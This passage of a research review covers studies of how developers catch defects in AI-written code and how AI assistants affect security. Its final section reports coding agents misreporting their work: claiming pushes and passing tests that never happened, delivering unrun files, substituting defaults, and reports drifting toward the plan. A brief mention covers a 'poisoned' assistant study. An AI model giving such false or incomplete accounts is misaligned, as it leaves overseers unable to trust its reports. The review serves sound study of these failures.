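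A defect can be silent because any set of tests tries only some of the inputs a program might receive. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a code change "plausible" if it passes a particular set of tests, and treat correctness as a much broader claim about what the software is meant to do. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that ten current coding agents reported work as finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 51% of respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

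The researchers divided the six tasks into two sets of three, and everyone did one set in each of two rounds. Each round had one task with correct code, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The researchers counterbalanced which set came first and the order of these three conditions, which stayed the same for each person in both rounds. Each function therefore had a silent defect for about twelve people and was correct or visibly broken for the rest.

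Between rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. They had also already dealt with a visible failure, so they started round two with good reason to distrust the agent.

The participants were 19 to 35 years old. Six rated themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. They wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that took physiological measurements. One person did nothing in their last silent-defect task, which left 71 outcomes instead of 72.

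### Which defects people fixed

The correction rate varied enormously from task to task:

| Task | What the defective code did | What would expose it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund, which should total zero | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | The same tag in upper and lower case | 6 of 12 (50%) |
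| Waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest one | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed reading, not the latest one | Two readings for one machine, listed out of order | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Attendance | Dropped members from any class after their first | One member who attends two classes | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Timetable | Merged back-to-back classes in the same room | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 (8%) |

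The timetable defect was a single wrong character, "<=" where the code needed "<". It made the code join two time slots that touch, which looks reasonable unless you remember that the brief treats them as separate classes. Rushing does not explain why people missed it, since they spent an average of 8.7 minutes on that task, compared with 6.1 on billing.

With about twelve people per task, the rates for individual tasks are rough. The 95% interval is about 43% to 95% for billing and 0% to 38% for the timetable. Task order may also have affected the rates. The tasks in each set seem to have come in a fixed order, with the timetable first, so people who got its silent defect always got it at the start of a round. Still, the overall rate of 39% clearly depends on which six defects the researchers chose. It would have been much higher with six defects like the one in billing and much lower with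 six like the one in the timetable.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the correlation between skill and success was statistically significant (ρ = 0.34, p = 0.041). People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at catching the defects than people who rarely did, so using agents a lot may not teach people to check their work.

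### A refund that never reaches the total

The billing task shows why a sensible check can fail. The function has to work out what each member owes:

total = approved charges − refunds

Cancelled charges should have no effect. The defective code treated refunds like cancellations, so it calculated:

total = approved charges

The error in the total is therefore exactly the amount of the refunds, and it is zero in any test that contains no refund. Suppose a participant tries some inputs for a member called Ana:

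| Test | Correct total | Defective total | Exposes the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved charges of €40 and €30 | €70 | €70 | No |
| Approved charge of €40, cancelled charge of €25 | €40 | €40 | No |
| Approved charge of €40, refund of €40 | €0 | €40 | Yes |

The second test is a good one, because cancellations are one of the requirements and a different defect might well have involved them. A participant who ran it could reasonably think she had been careful, but repeating it with different amounts would never reveal the error.

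The third test only helps if she knows what the answer should be. If she runs it without working out that Ana owes nothing, €40 may look fine, since Ana had a €40 charge. Once she sees the problem, she still has to fix it and test again. For example, if she tells the agent to subtract everything that isn't an approved charge, the refund test will pass, but the function will also subtract cancellations, and the second test will give €15 instead of €40.

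She could also find the defect without any test by reading the code and noticing that it skips refunds.

### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 silent-defect cases through these stages, using people's messages to the agent, the code they ran and the changes they made.

| Stage reached | Both rounds (71) | Round one (36) | Round two (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 | 33 | 32 |
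| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Of the 43 failures, only six came from people who relied entirely on the automatic checks. In another 23, people did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example from the brief or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five more, they examined a real risk other than the planted defect, as in the cancellation test above. So in 34 of the 43 failures, people never had evidence of the defect in front of them.

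In another five cases, they had the evidence but did not realise what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Participants fixed two defects outside the main route, which brings the total to 28. The paper's text attributes both fixes to reading and editing the code, but a caption attributes one to a generic check. If these two are counted as recognised, participants detected 32 of the 71 defects (45%) and corrected 28 (39%). The gap between detection and correction was much larger for the estimated price in the aquarium task, which nobody corrected. Here the defect was a mistake in a short function that participants could edit and rerun as often as they liked.

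The stages suggest that a display could help most by helping people produce the right evidence. People with this evidence fixed the defect in 26 of 35 cases (74%). If everyone without it had been given it and done equally well, the overall correction rate would have been about 75% instead of 39%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who think of the right test are likely to be better at reading its result too.

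The stage counts also depend on the researchers' judgement of what each check was for. Two of them independently coded a sample and agreed 75% of the time. A participant who read the code silently could also have checked more than the records show.

### Better in round two, but perhaps also more suspicious

People fixed 28% of the silent defects in round one and 51% in round two. The improvement remained significant after the researchers accounted for differences between the tasks (p = 0.009).

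Nearly everyone did extra checks in both rounds, with no increase in round two. But in round two people more often checked something relevant, and they were better at interpreting what they found. Of those who had evidence of the defect, 11 of 15 recognised it in round one and 19 of 20 in round two.

Practice and the results people saw between the rounds may each explain part of this. One participant had been confident about all three of their first solutions, then learned that one had failed. "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions," they said, and they checked more thoroughly afterwards. People using an agent at work seldom get a report of the errors they missed, so the round-one rate is probably the better guide to ordinary use, although even in that round two thirds of the tasks involved defective code.

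A more suspicious person might also spend longer on correct code, or break it while trying to fix it. The experiment was well suited to measuring this, because it included 72 tasks in which the agent's code was correct, and the researchers recorded every change people made. But Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how people handled those tasks. Without a false alarm rate, readers cannot calculate sensitivity or the criterion.

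The interpretation could depend heavily on the missing false alarm rate. With a detection rate of 45%, a false alarm rate of 5% would give a d′ of about 1.5, meaning that people could tell good code from bad fairly well but were reluctant to object. A false alarm rate of 30% would give a d′ of about 0.4, meaning that they could barely tell the difference.

However, random objections can't explain the 28 fixes, because participants had to repair the specific defect. Someone who simply distrusted all of the agent's code would not have known what to change.

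### Confidence, time and eye movements

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they chose 4 or 5. In round one, average confidence was 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. In round two, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Participants' confidence was therefore a poor indicator of whether they had fixed the defect.

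Confidence also did not fall much after people saw their results. The average for silent-defect tasks went from 4.17 to 4.09, which could easily be due to chance. Beginners fixed far fewer defects than advanced programmers but were not correspondingly less confident.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these answers were more useful. The average rating was 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for defects they missed. Sixteen people fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings did not work well for comparing people, since one person's 4 may be another's 3. But a person who reports checking less carefully than usual may be more likely to have missed a defect.

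The time people spent on a task was a stronger sign of whether they caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of that difference must come from the extra work after finding a defect, since the person then has to repair it and test the code again. Making everyone spend eleven minutes would not necessarily have led them to the right test, and the timetable task shows that people can spend a long time on code without finding the defect.

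When people fixed a defect, they spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases. A system that measures a supervisor's attention by counting clicks and keystrokes may therefore record the most valuable work as inactivity.

The eye tracking was less helpful, because the pattern that distinguished successful tasks overall did not hold among the sixteen people who fixed one defect and missed the other. Overall, people's eyes paused less often in successful tasks (147 times per minute compared with 167) and made shorter jumps between pauses. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), another eye-tracking study of code review, treats long jumps as a sign that a reviewer is skipping parts of the code, which would fit with the shorter jumps in successful tasks. Among the sixteen, however, the length of the jumps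 no longer differed reliably, and their eyes paused slightly *more* often per minute when they succeeded. The overall pattern may have reflected differences between people who tend to catch defects and people who don't, which would make it useless for telling when a particular person has stopped paying attention.

The physiological signals did no better. The pulse readings from the glasses were too noisy to use. The watch's heart and breathing measures did not distinguish defective code from correct code, or defects people fixed from defects they missed. These measures mainly showed people becoming calmer as the session went on.

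### The task after a visible failure

The interviews had suggested that a visible failure makes people check more carefully. Overall, the experiment found no such effect. People fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, and 40% of those that came after it. This is a weak test, though, because in round two even the people in the "before" group had already encountered a visible failure in round one.

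People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. That task looked to participants like any other success, because the agent wrote code and the checks passed. One such success may have been enough to make people relax.

This result is interesting but uncertain. The 11 cases come from six people, and if a few of them happened to be weak programmers, that could explain much of the difference. In a test that kept each person's cases together, the p-value was 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

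The published counts also seem to be off by one. The two groups add up to 13 fixes, but both the 40% figure and the overall total of 28 imply 14. The missing fix probably belongs to the first group, because 13 of 24 against 1 of 11 gives the p-value of 0.023 that the paper reports for a simpler test. If it belonged to the second group, that p-value would be about 0.14.

Another problem is that the groups did not face the same mix of defects. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty (p = 0.020), but only the equipment and waiting-list tasks appeared in both groups.

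The equipment and waiting-list tasks allow a fairer comparison. If the tasks came in a fixed order, the six people who had a correct task in between met silent defects only in these two tasks. Six others met the same defects at the same point in each round, but directly after a visible failure. Across both groups, people fixed 9 of the 23 defects in these tasks. The first group fixed 1 of 11, so the second must have fixed 8 of 12. Differences between the tasks would then not explain the gap, but differences between the people in the two groups still could.

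Even if the effect is real, the experiment can't show whether people relaxed because of the success or just because time had passed. To separate the two, researchers could give some people a break of the same length instead of a correct task.

Errors can have a more lasting effect on whether people want to use an AI tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But the bids measure willingness to rely on the tool, and someone who trusts an agent less may still not know which test to run on its code.

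## Controlled studies of developers judging AI-generated code

Most people who missed a defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues never ran a test that could have exposed it. In simpler experiments, programmers don't need to run a test. They only decide whether a few lines of code are correct, and they still miss about half of the errors even though everything they need to find them is on the screen.

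*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that state something that must be true when the program runs and stop the program with an error if it isn't. For a function that sorts a list, an assertion might state that the sorted list is as long as the original. Some researchers hope that developers will be able to check a few assertions instead of reading all the code an AI has written, but this only works if developers can tell correct assertions from wrong ones.

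Each participant got ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion about its result. Older language models (GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4) wrote the assertions, and half of them were wrong. The researchers asked participants to assume the functions were correct. About two thirds of the participants were professional developers.

They accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the wrong ones. The detection rate is therefore 49.0% and the false alarm rate 26.1%, which gives:

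d′ = z(0.490) − z(0.261) = −0.025 + 0.640 ≈ 0.62

c = −½[z(0.490) + z(0.261)] = −½(−0.025 − 0.640) ≈ +0.33

The positive c means people leaned towards accepting. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that programmers may be inclined to accept what an AI produces, or that finding a fault in a logical statement may be harder than confirming the statement.

The low d′ is the bigger problem. With a neutral criterion, people with the same d′ would catch 62% of the wrong assertions instead of 49%, but they would also reject 38% of the correct ones instead of 26%. Overall accuracy would rise by less than one percentage point, so telling programmers to be more suspicious would mostly replace missed errors with false alarms.

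Participants were about as confident when they misjudged an assertion as when they judged it correctly. Average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases, whether or not the assertion itself was correct.

### Comparing values instead of positions

One function in the study takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and returns True if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. Kaufman and colleagues give an example of a wrong assertion that a language model might write for it. In mathematical notation, it is:

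If the result is True, then |a − b| < threshold for some a and b in the list with a ≠ b.

The condition a ≠ b is meant to stop the assertion from comparing a number with itself. But it compares the numbers' values when it should compare their positions in the list, so it also skips pairs of equal numbers at different positions.

Given the list 4, 9, 4 and a threshold of 2, the function correctly returns True because the first and last entries are 0 apart. The assertion skips that pair because both values are 4. It compares only 4 and 9, which are 5 apart, so it fails and stops a correct program. It would have passed with the list 4, 5, 9. A programmer who tries only lists without repeated numbers will never see the problem.

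The assertion also checks nothing when the result is False, so a broken function that always returned False would pass. Kaufman and colleagues call this gap an error of completeness and the mix-up of values and positions an error of correctness. Their experiment counted an assertion as incorrect only if it could fail on a correct result.

Only about 18% of the people who saw a wrong assertion for this function rejected it, while 23% of those who saw a correct one rejected that. The researchers give separate results for four other functions too:

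| What the function does | Wrong assertion rejected | Correct assertion rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the items two lists share | 10% | 8% | 0.1 |
| Checks for two numbers that are close together | 18% | 23% | −0.2 |
| Checks whether two strings of brackets can balance | 82% | 82% | 0.0 |
| Finds the largest even number in a range | 60% | 39% | 0.5 |
| Checks whether one of three integers is the sum of the others | 75% | 18% | 1.6 |

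These functions are not typical, because the researchers chose the three where accuracy on the two assertions differed most and the two where it differed least. The d′ values are also rough, since only about 14 people saw each assertion. But the examples show differences that an average can hide. People almost always accepted the assertions for the shared items and almost always rejected those for the brackets, and they could not tell right from wrong in either case.

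The wrong assertion about three integers was easier to catch because it left out a requirement, that all three numbers must be integers. People could find the omission by checking the assertion against each requirement in the description. That method doesn't work for the assertion about close numbers, which seems to cover the requirement. To see the error, someone has to think of a list with a repeated number.

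Ten other programmers judged assertions for these five functions while thinking aloud. When they decided an assertion was wrong, they had usually suspected it first and then looked for an input that would confirm the suspicion. In the main experiment, people took 123 seconds on average to reject a wrong assertion and 97 to accept one. Some of the extra time may therefore have gone into confirming a suspicion.

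The ten people in the think-aloud study made 50 judgements. They used intuition in 12, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Overall, they were right 78% of the time, while people in the main experiment were right roughly 56% of the time on a similar mix of the same assertions. Having to explain themselves to a researcher may have made the ten more careful. Most of the ten were experienced programmers, but experience did not predict accuracy in the main experiment. Experience did predict accuracy in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where people also had to come up with tests and repair the code.

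### Explanations beside the code

Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether a plain English comment helps people judge an assertion, and expected that it would. Some assertions had no comment. Others had one that matched the assertion exactly, described a stricter condition, left out part of the condition, or both added and omitted something. For the function that finds shared items, for instance, the incomplete comment described the result as sorted but left out that each item appears only once.

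Comments gave no overall benefit, and even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy. People seemed to read the comments, since they took 105 to 115 seconds with one and 94 seconds without.

Incomplete comments appear to have made people less accurate. People were right 54.3% of the time with an incomplete comment and 62.7% of the time with no comment, though the researchers treat this difference as anecdotal. The difference between incomplete and exact comments was statistically significant (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). People were also more confident with an incomplete comment (4.25) than with none (3.99).

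The evidence on accuracy is not very strong, because the researchers compared several kinds of comment without correcting for multiple comparisons. They also found no clear drop in accuracy for the other two kinds of poor comment. It is still plausible that incomplete comments are the most misleading kind. An incomplete comment can be true but omit what the reader needs, like the agent's self-report in the Lyon example, while a comment that contradicts the code gives the reader a reason to look again.

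### Spotting a flaw, accepting it and leaving it in the program

Participants in these experiments only judged the code. Developers usually encounter AI-written code while building something, and researchers have studied that in other ways. Three measures are easy to confuse: how often people recognise a flaw when asked to judge the code, how often they accept flawed code while working, and how secure the finished program is.

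These three measures can differ widely, and none can be calculated from the other two. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant offers 100 programmers a login function that stores passwords as readable text. If asked to review the function, 70 would object. But they see it while busy building a website, and 60 accept it. Later, 25 of those 60 replace it, perhaps after running a security scanner, and 10 of the 40 who refused it write something equally unsafe themselves. In the end, 45 of the 100 websites are insecure, so the three measures are 70%, 60% and 45%.

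The security of finished programs depends as much on the assistant as on the programmers. If a better assistant offered the unsafe function to only 20 of the 100 programmers building websites, and all 20 kept it, far fewer of the websites could be insecure even though nobody caught the mistake.

### Attention checks in code completion

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, studied which code suggestions people accept while they work. They gave 55 students in a first-year programming course an hour to solve an exercise with a tool that suggested one line of code at a time, which students could accept by pressing Tab. The tool was designed to occasionally suggest a line that didn't fit, such as subtracting one from a counter when the student needed to add one. Students didn't know about these *attention checks*, and failed one if they accepted the line without immediately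 changing it.

Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab tended to fail more checks (ρ = 0.73). But accepting suggestions indiscriminately raises both numbers, and the planted suggestions themselves count towards the Tab rate. The correlation could therefore come entirely from differences in how readily students accept any suggestion (criterion), rather than how well they tell planted suggestions from ordinary ones (sensitivity). Separating the two would require comparing how often each student accepted planted lines and ordinary ones.

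A student could pass a check without noticing the mistake. Students ignored about half of all suggestions, and ignoring a planted one counted as a pass, so a student who never looked at the suggestions would have had a perfect score. Accepting a planted suggestion and then editing it also counted as a pass, even if the edit left the mistake in place.

Students who looked at suggestions for longer failed slightly fewer checks (ρ = −0.26), and those who failed more checks wrote programs that passed slightly fewer tests (ρ = −0.17). With 55 students, correlations this weak could be due to chance. A plausible reason failed checks had little effect on the final program is that students could run their code as often as they liked, which would soon expose mistakes such as a counter that goes the wrong way.

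### Early security experiments

Security flaws usually don't become obvious like that, because the program still does what its user wants. Two early experiments on whether AI help makes programs less secure came to different conclusions. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the designs of both.

In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students program a shopping list in C, with or without help from OpenAI's code-cushman-001 model. Students with the model produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without it, and the researchers concluded that the model did not introduce new security risks.

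In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The 47 participants were students and professionals, and the assistant used OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 model. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), the study used five tasks across Python, JavaScript and C.

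The difference in tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Sandoval and colleagues used a single task in C, a language in which programmers easily make dangerous memory errors even without an AI. Perry and colleagues chose tasks specifically about security, where an assistant can suggest code that works but uses an unsafe method. The participants and models also differed, and neither experiment separated these possible causes. The results don't strictly contradict each other, since a rate "at most 10% higher" still allows for some increase.

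A third experiment, by Asare and colleagues, also suggests that the task matters. According to Jost and colleagues, its 25 participants wrote two programs in C with and without the assistant GitHub Copilot. Participants wrote more secure code with Copilot on the harder problem, but Copilot made no difference to security on the easier one.

All of these assistants are now long out of date, which is a serious limitation when the outcome depends on what the assistant suggests. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that, by 2023, a repeat of an earlier test had already found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%.

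### Finished programs with and without Gemini

Jost and colleagues ran a larger and more recent experiment with developers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. They assigned the developers to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version, and analyzed results from 159 people, 53 in each group. The task was to write a small Python web application that let users register, log in, and add or delete links to websites. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working programs for five common vulnerabilities.

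| Vulnerability | What an attacker could do | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | Read or crack the passwords in a stolen database | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | Run database commands by typing them into a form | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | Plant code that runs in other users' browsers | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | Make a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted request | 96% | 93% | 96% |
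| Poor input validation | Submit data that the program should refuse | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Average number avoided, out of 5 | | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

The average program in every group had about three of the five vulnerabilities. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

AI help made the clearest difference to password storage, which was insecure in 40% of programs written without AI and 19% of those written with it. A simple test gives p ≈ 0.01, but this is one of five comparisons. Perhaps Gemini usually suggests a safe way to store passwords. Hardly anyone protected their program against request forgery. This is another error of omission, because the program works normally without the protection and no line of code looks wrong.

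Participants said they adopted about 57% of Gemini's suggestions, but the researchers saw only the finished programs, so they could not tell whether a vulnerability came from a suggestion the developer had accepted or from the developer's own code. An improvement in password storage could therefore come from better suggestions, even if developers checked them no more carefully.

The groups may also have become less comparable during the study. The researchers excluded 30 people who had not used their assigned tools, 14 of them in the free Gemini group. That group also had the most programs that didn't work, 12 of 53, compared with 6 without AI and 3 with paid Gemini.

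Programming experience helped a little. About five more years raised the odds of avoiding a vulnerability by 23% in the study's statistical model. Security experience did not help. People who reported some avoided slightly fewer vulnerabilities on average (1.95) than people who reported none (2.20), but this difference could be chance, and a single course counted as security experience.

### Professionals working with a coding agent

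In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Gemini CLI, an AI coding tool that runs in a terminal. The task instructions did not mention security. None of the 14 mentioned it in their first prompt either, although they had just been discussing it (another passage in the paper gives the number who left it out as 12 of 14). Only two caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out.

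One of these problems was in code for updating a user's profile. The code took the user's ID from the request itself. Suppose Ana's ID is 17 and Ben's is 18. A test in which Ana changes her own display name would pass, because her browser sends 17 with the new name. But Ana could also send 18 and rename Ben. The developer who caught the flaw noticed that the code never checked whether the request came from the profile's owner.

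The other developer asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it mentioned denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a service with requests. The developer admitted not having thought of these. Asking is useful, but it tests the AI's ability to find problems rather than the developer's ability to recognise them.

Two out of 14 can't be compared with the 49% detection rate for assertions, because the researchers didn't plant the same flaws for everyone and participants chose which of three tasks to do. The proportion is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 43%. One participant who was satisfied with the output said he would not have been satisfied with it in his actual job.

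Researchers have more control when they plant the flaws themselves. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh and colleagues studied 30 professional developers, some of whom used a "poisoned" assistant (one that an attacker has manipulated to suggest insecure code). Developers with the poisoned tool were more likely to write insecure code, according to a summary by Jost and colleagues.

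In a 2025 experiment, Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT's answers to include insecure code. Bappy and colleagues report that developers often trusted suggestions such as MD5, an outdated way to protect passwords, without checking them properly. Security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. The reduction alone doesn't show whether developers got better at recognising insecure code or only became warier of everything the AI suggested.

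*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which each participant will repair vulnerabilities both with a language model and by hand. The researchers will use separate tests for whether the program still works and whether the repair is secure, because a superficial repair can pass the first and fail the second.

### The effort of checking

Checking AI-written code also takes effort, even when the AI saves effort elsewhere. In *When Help Hurts* (2026), Fan, Liu and colleagues compared suggestions inside the editor, a chat window, a more structured way of prompting, and no AI, using three Python tasks and 60 participants. All three kinds of AI help used the same language model, so differences between them came from the interface. According to a review on the website CHI 2026 map, AI help reduced people's workload and let them finish faster and write more correct code.

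Stress and fatigue rose over the tasks, and part of the rise correlated with what the researchers call *verification load*. They calculated this from failed runs, the time until the code first compiled, rewritten code, pauses and switches. This measures checking only indirectly, because someone who is stuck also pauses, rewrites code and has failed runs. The link with fatigue also doesn't show that tired people miss more errors. To test that, researchers could plant the same errors early in a session for some people and late for others.

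Studies disagree about whether AI help reduces workload. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that it raised workload when people had to understand existing code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. The paper's explanation is that people still had to understand the code themselves, and also had to compare the AI's answers with their own understanding. This need not conflict with the result from Fan, Liu and colleagues. An assistant that writes code saves some typing and thinking, which can outweigh the effort of checking, but there is less to save when the task is to understand existing code.

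*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) found that developers in controlled sessions reported a lower workload when they used either Copilot's chat or its suggestions in the editor. But when 22 developers recorded 445 tasks from their everyday work, they rated the mental effort higher for the 120 or so in which they used AI. They may have had to do more checking at work, but they may also have used AI mainly for the harder tasks.

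## False claims of success and plausible wrong results

The programmers who judged assertions had everything they needed on the screen. Someone who returns to a finished agent run usually starts with the agent's own report of what it did, and may not look at anything else.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that research on trust in automation has generally assumed that a designer built the display. A fuel gauge takes its reading from the tank, so a pilot's mistaken belief about the fuel doesn't change it. But an agent's self-report comes from the same language model that did the work, so a misunderstanding can make both the work and the report wrong. If an agent wrongly concludes that the €250 room in Lyon has free cancellation, it will book the room and then report, without lying, that the booking can be cancelled.

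Plausible wrong results are hard to catch because many people open the trace only when a result looks odd, as some did in the live Magentic-UI sessions. An incorrect bill of €250 for two nights wouldn't make them look again, as a bill of €25,000 would.

### Five kinds of hidden error

The clearest false claims of success are reports of actions the agent never took. One coding agent in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, the shared copy of the project. According to the log, it had read some files, made three edits and checked the status of its changes, but it never ran the command that uploads them.

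An agent can also claim success without checking. Another agent reported "All tests pass," but in its twelve logged actions it had only read files or searched the text of the tests, never run them. The tests might well have passed, but the agent had no way of knowing. Sometimes an agent checks a different version of its work from the one it delivers. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

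A missing value replaced by an estimate or a default is harder to spot, because the result looks like any other number. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answered a colleague's unexpected question with "1-2 weeks", although nothing it had seen supported any estimate. Anthropic tested its models on a script that counted missing ages as zero. The script gave a mean age of 35.24 for 42 people, two of whom had no recorded age, so the mean of the 40 known ages is 37.0. Both figures are believable, so looking at the mean would not reveal the error. In the published examples, Claude Opus 4.8 corrected the mean and told the user, while Claude Mythos 5 kept the zeros and described them as the script's convention, but warned that they lowered the result.

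An agent makes an unstated assumption when its work is right only if something it never mentioned is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The fix depended on the search page using the default, but the page requested 100 results every time, so the change had no effect.

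The last kind is an incomplete search. An agent that has to review every file in a project might skip a third of them, list the problems it found in the rest and call the review complete. Everything on the list can be right, as with the incomplete recipe lists in the live Magentic-UI study.

### How little of the work a self-report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work appears in its report. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions and 355,942 agent actions recorded while developers worked on their own projects. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its final message. The software around the agent, rather than the agent itself, records the log.

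*Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions the report refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. An agent might take 59 actions and then report that it fixed the login code, changed a setting, added a test and got all the tests to pass. If each claim matches a different action, omission (the share of actions missing from the report) is 1 − 4/59, or 93.2%. If the agent never ran the tests, only three claims match and omission is 1 − 3/59, or 94.9%, the same as the study's median. The study's mean was 90.6%, so reports covered 9.4% of the agent's actions on average.

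The omissions are less serious than this number suggests. A report that mentioned all 59 actions would be as long as the log, and most users don't care about details such as repeated file reads. The method also matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated 39 files" counts as a reference to a single edit. Finally, the researchers compared only the last message with the log of the whole session, which can contain several requests. There were about seven agent responses per session, so the agent may have reported some of the "omitted" work earlier.

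The researchers also gave each report to a language model and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. They scored the list against the log with F1, which here is twice the number of matching actions divided by the combined length of the list and the log. The average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, so the model could reconstruct little of the log from the report.

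Length explains most of this too. A reader who correctly infers four actions from a completely accurate four-claim report on 59 actions would get an F1 of 8/63, or 0.13, close to the study's median of 0.14.

Agents normally gave short accounts of their work, whether or not the work was good. Omissions were only 1.6 percentage points more common in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a user can't treat a short account as a warning sign.

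### Reports that drift towards the plan

An agent often departs from its plan, and its report may then match the plan more closely than what it did. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and makes the edit but doesn't run anything, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both claims match the plan, but the log contains no test run.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich score this as the share of the report's actions that appear in the same order in the plan, minus the share that appear in the same order in the log. In this example the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

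Across the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, the median score was exactly zero and 38.7% of scores were positive, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more. But scores tended to be higher when agents strayed further from their plans (ρ = 0.55). In the study's statistical model, an agent that followed none of its plan scored 0.77 higher than one that followed all of it, and accounting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed this difference.

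The measure is crude because it sorts all actions into six types, and a text search and a test run can both count as running a command. It could therefore treat "All tests pass" as consistent with a log in which no tests ran. The score and the amount of straying both depend on the same log, so an unusual log could raise them together. The researchers don't conclude that agents meant to mislead or that the agents' claims about outcomes were wrong.

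If the drift is real, though, comparing the agent's final report with the plan the user approved is a less reliable check than it seems, because the two may match even when the agent did something else.

### Why the 35% figure carries no weight

In the study, 35.3% of the claims were rated unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from this figure. A language model had judged many of the claims, and when the researchers checked 99 of its judgements by hand, they agreed with only 55, little better than chance (κ = 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

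The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported and rejected only 7 of the 36 that the coder found supported, so the true share could be higher than 35.3%. The hand-coded sample can't give a better estimate because the researchers chose it to include a spread of the model's verdicts.

Nobody read the reports as part of the study either, so it measures what the reports contain but not how often a developer would have believed "All tests pass" or asked to see the results.

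### How often agents claim success falsely

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* has a more reliable figure, also from SWE-chat. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. Other numbers in the paper imply that about one in five claims was false or unsupported. Some were minor, such as a wrong file count.

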